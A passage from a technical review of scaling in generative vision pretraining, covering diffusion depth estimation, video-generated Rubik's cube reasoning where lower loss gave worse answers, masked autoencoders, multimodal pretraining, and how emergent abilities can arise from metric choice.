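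The closest thing to a full test uses image diffusion models. *Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models for Perceptual Tasks* (Ravishankar, Patel et al., 2024) pretrained six diffusion transformers, from 14.8 million to 1.9 billion parameters, to generate ImageNet pictures of a given class, then fine-tuned each one to estimate depth on the same synthetic indoor scenes. Depth error fell as a power law in model size.

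Larger networks might learn depth better even without good pretraining, so Ravishankar and colleagues ran a second experiment that held size constant. They pretrained a 458-million-parameter model for 60,000, 80,000, 100,000 or 120,000 steps and fine-tuned all four versions identically. More pretraining again lowered the depth error. This isolates the effect of pretraining, as the second half of the claim requires, but the longest run was only twice the length of the shortest, and many curves look like a power law over so narrow a range. The generators also received ImageNet's class labels during pretraining, so they did not learn from generation alone.

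For video generators, the evidence consists mostly of comparisons between two models. The larger V-WALT had better frozen features than the smaller one on five of six tests. King and colleagues found that stronger generators aligned better with captions, but the generators differed in far more than scale. Video features therefore tend to improve with scale, though not on every task.

### When a lower loss comes with worse answers

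Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, found that generative loss can be a misleading guide to ability. They trained video diffusion transformers to generate videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube going through nine prescribed moves. The models received the list of moves and the first frame, which always showed a solved cube. The camera showed only three faces, so the models had to keep track of stickers that moved out of sight. A program checked every visible sticker after each move.

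The loss followed an approximate power law across seven model sizes. After 1.5 million training videos, the model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 70 million, but it got all 12 visible stickers right in only 3.7% of the checked frames, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. With far more training, the larger model reached 83.7%.

Within a single model, accuracy generally rose as loss fell. This relationship did not hold between models of different sizes, which is where a developer would want to use it. One plausible reason is that the loss averages over the whole compressed video, while the answer depends on the colours of a few small squares.

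These results came from models that generated the frames in order. Models that generated all the frames together, as Wan does, never got a complete sequence right. The moves themselves were easy to learn. When Guo and colleagues represented the stickers as symbols, a network with only 2.8 million parameters correctly predicted the visible colours after 20 moves in 99.9% of cases.

A model with poor accuracy on the cube could still produce good depth maps, because a perception model receives the real frames. But together with the ImageNet result, the experiment shows that generative loss can be a misleading guide to ability, so the only safe way to find out how a task scales is to measure performance on that task. Classification kept improving when the loss had hardly any room left to fall, and the cube model with the lower loss gave worse answers.

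### Scaling without generation

Video models that cannot generate a clip from a description also improve with size. *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) presents 4DS, a family of masked autoencoders with 20 million to 22 billion parameters. The models are trained with 95% of each video's patches hidden, according to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), and one version was trained on a collection of 170 million videos.

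The frozen features of 4DS, a masked autoencoder, kept improving at camera pose, depth and action recognition as the model grew. The 4DS experiments cover several tasks and a much wider range of model sizes than any comparison of video generators described here. The evidence that video pretraining scales is therefore broader for masked autoencoding than for generation.

A pretraining objective can improve steadily with scale and still be inefficient. V-JEPA, with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters as the largest 4DS model, recognised actions better. Steady improvement would therefore be a weak reason to choose video generation as the objective. Generation would have to improve faster than other objectives, or start from a higher level, with the same training compute.

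### Whether learning to generate improves understanding

Two studies from 2026 tested the second half another way, by training one network on several objectives and varying the amount of generative training. Their results differed.

Tong and colleagues trained networks on 20 billion tokens of visual question answering and 80 billion tokens of other data. When the other data was unlabelled video, the network answered questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual question answering alone. Using plain text or captioned images instead also helped, so the benefit may have come from more varied data rather than from generation.

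*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more direct test, which kept the image-understanding data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of image-generation data. Question-answering scores fluctuated slightly, with no clear trend. Adding understanding data, however, clearly improved generation. The pattern was the same whether the network worked with raw pixels or VAE latents.

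*UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises several other controlled studies in similar terms, noting that the benefits of generation depend on the task. Tong and colleagues' result might differ because they used video, but neither study includes an experiment that changes only that factor.

Both studies also combine generation with feature prediction. By default, their networks generate images as features from the image-text encoder SigLIP 2. A network trained this way is closer to V-JEPA than one would expect from its diffusion loss. Tong and colleagues got better answers with SigLIP 2 than with the kind of VAE latent that Wan uses.

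A smaller experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests why generation can seem useless in one test and valuable in another. The researchers rendered scenes of simple objects and removed one concept, such as yellow, from all the captions and questions but not from the generation data. The network could draw yellow objects but could not answer questions about them. The researchers then put the concept back and trained for 2,000 more steps. Networks that had learned to draw a colour or shape learned to recognise it faster, and their average accuracy was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of networks that had never encountered it.

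This fits the pattern in GenCeption and Vision Banana, which needed further training before they gave good answers. A benchmark that allows no such training could miss much of what a generator has learned. The paper also suggests that generation builds a geometric foundation that fine-tuning can activate. Its experiment doesn't test this, because the fine-tuning covered only colour and shape. Before fine-tuning, learning to draw objects in particular positions or sizes barely helped the model answer questions about them.

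### What counts as emergence

Scaling laws describe gradual change, but some researchers expect large vision models to gain new abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. If a test gives credit only when every digit of a sum is right, steady improvement in accuracy on individual digits can look like a sudden jump.

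The cube experiment is a visual example, because Guo and colleagues scored single stickers, complete frames and complete sequences. Suppose each sticker is correct with the same probability, independently of the others. A frame shows 12 stickers, and a nine-move sequence has 108.

| Stickers correct | Frames with no error | Sequences with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 54% | 0.4% |
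| 99% | 89% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When sticker accuracy increases from 95% to 99.9%, the sequence score rises from almost zero to a high level. This assumes independent errors, but real errors are more clustered. One model with 97 million parameters got 78% of stickers and 37% of frames right, whereas independent errors would have left only 5% of frames correct. Even with clustering, a small improvement in sticker accuracy can look like a sudden new ability if only complete sequences are scored.

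Such a jump can still matter, since a robot may need the whole sequence to be right. But it was predictable from the finer score, so it isn't evidence that scale produces unpredictable gains. Veo 3's large gain over Veo 2 on small mazes should be read with the same caution, because those scores count the best of ten attempts.

Wang and colleagues use "emergent" more loosely, to describe GenCeption's ability to process animals and robots after training on rendered people. This is better described as generalisation after fine-tuning, because the network learned to estimate depth from labelled examples and then applied this to new subjects. Wang and colleagues also do not show that the smaller version lacks this ability.

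An ability would be emergent in a vision backbone if a larger model could perform a new task, rather than apply a known task to new subjects. The task would have to be absent from fine-tuning, smaller models from the same family would have to fail at it with the same prompts and demonstrations, and the jump would also have to appear on a continuous score. Learning from demonstrations is a good candidate, since UniVid's small generator did not do it. If a much larger generator learned unfamiliar tasks from demonstrations, as GPT-3 did in language, there would be a strong case for calling that ability emergent.

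### What two sizes cannot show

Wang and colleagues call GenCeption's scaling results "preliminary", which is accurate because they compare only two model sizes and two sets of labelled videos. The larger model did have a lower depth error with either set.

Two model sizes are not enough to establish a curve, though, because a scaling law with an irreducible error has three unknown constants. With the larger set of labels, the average error was 0.094 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.071 at 14 billion. If the error could fall to zero, a power law through these points would predict an error of about 0.054 at 140 billion parameters, a 24% improvement over the 14-billion-parameter model. If the error could never fall below 0.06, an equally exact fit would predict 0.064, an improvement of only 10%.

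The two data volumes are even weaker evidence about generative pretraining, because they are amounts of depth labels, and Wang and colleagues did not vary how much video Wan was trained on before they adapted it. The larger Wan also needs roughly ten times as much computation per token, so its advantage could come from a bigger network or from more computation during pretraining.

A proper scaling curve would start with one family of video generators, in at least five sizes, trained on the same videos. The models need consistent proportions, because a network's shape can matter as much as its size. Guo and colleagues compared three networks of about 95 million parameters, all trained the same way. The share of correct frames ranged from 4% for a deep, narrow network to 37% for a wide, shallow one.

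The researchers would record the pretraining compute and save each model at several stages, so that they could separate the effect of model size from that of training length. At each stage they would measure the generative loss and performance on several tasks, such as depth, point tracking, action recognition and naming objects. They would have to keep the labelled data and the readout the same throughout. They would test frozen features to see what pretraining had supplied, then fine-tune the models to see how much of the advantage remained after adaptation.

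To test whether the gains are predictable, the researchers would set aside the largest model and predict its scores from those of the smaller models, as Yin and colleagues did for the loss. They would also train V-JEPA and masked autoencoders on the same videos with the same compute, because they could not conclude from a curve for generation alone that generation is the better use of compute.
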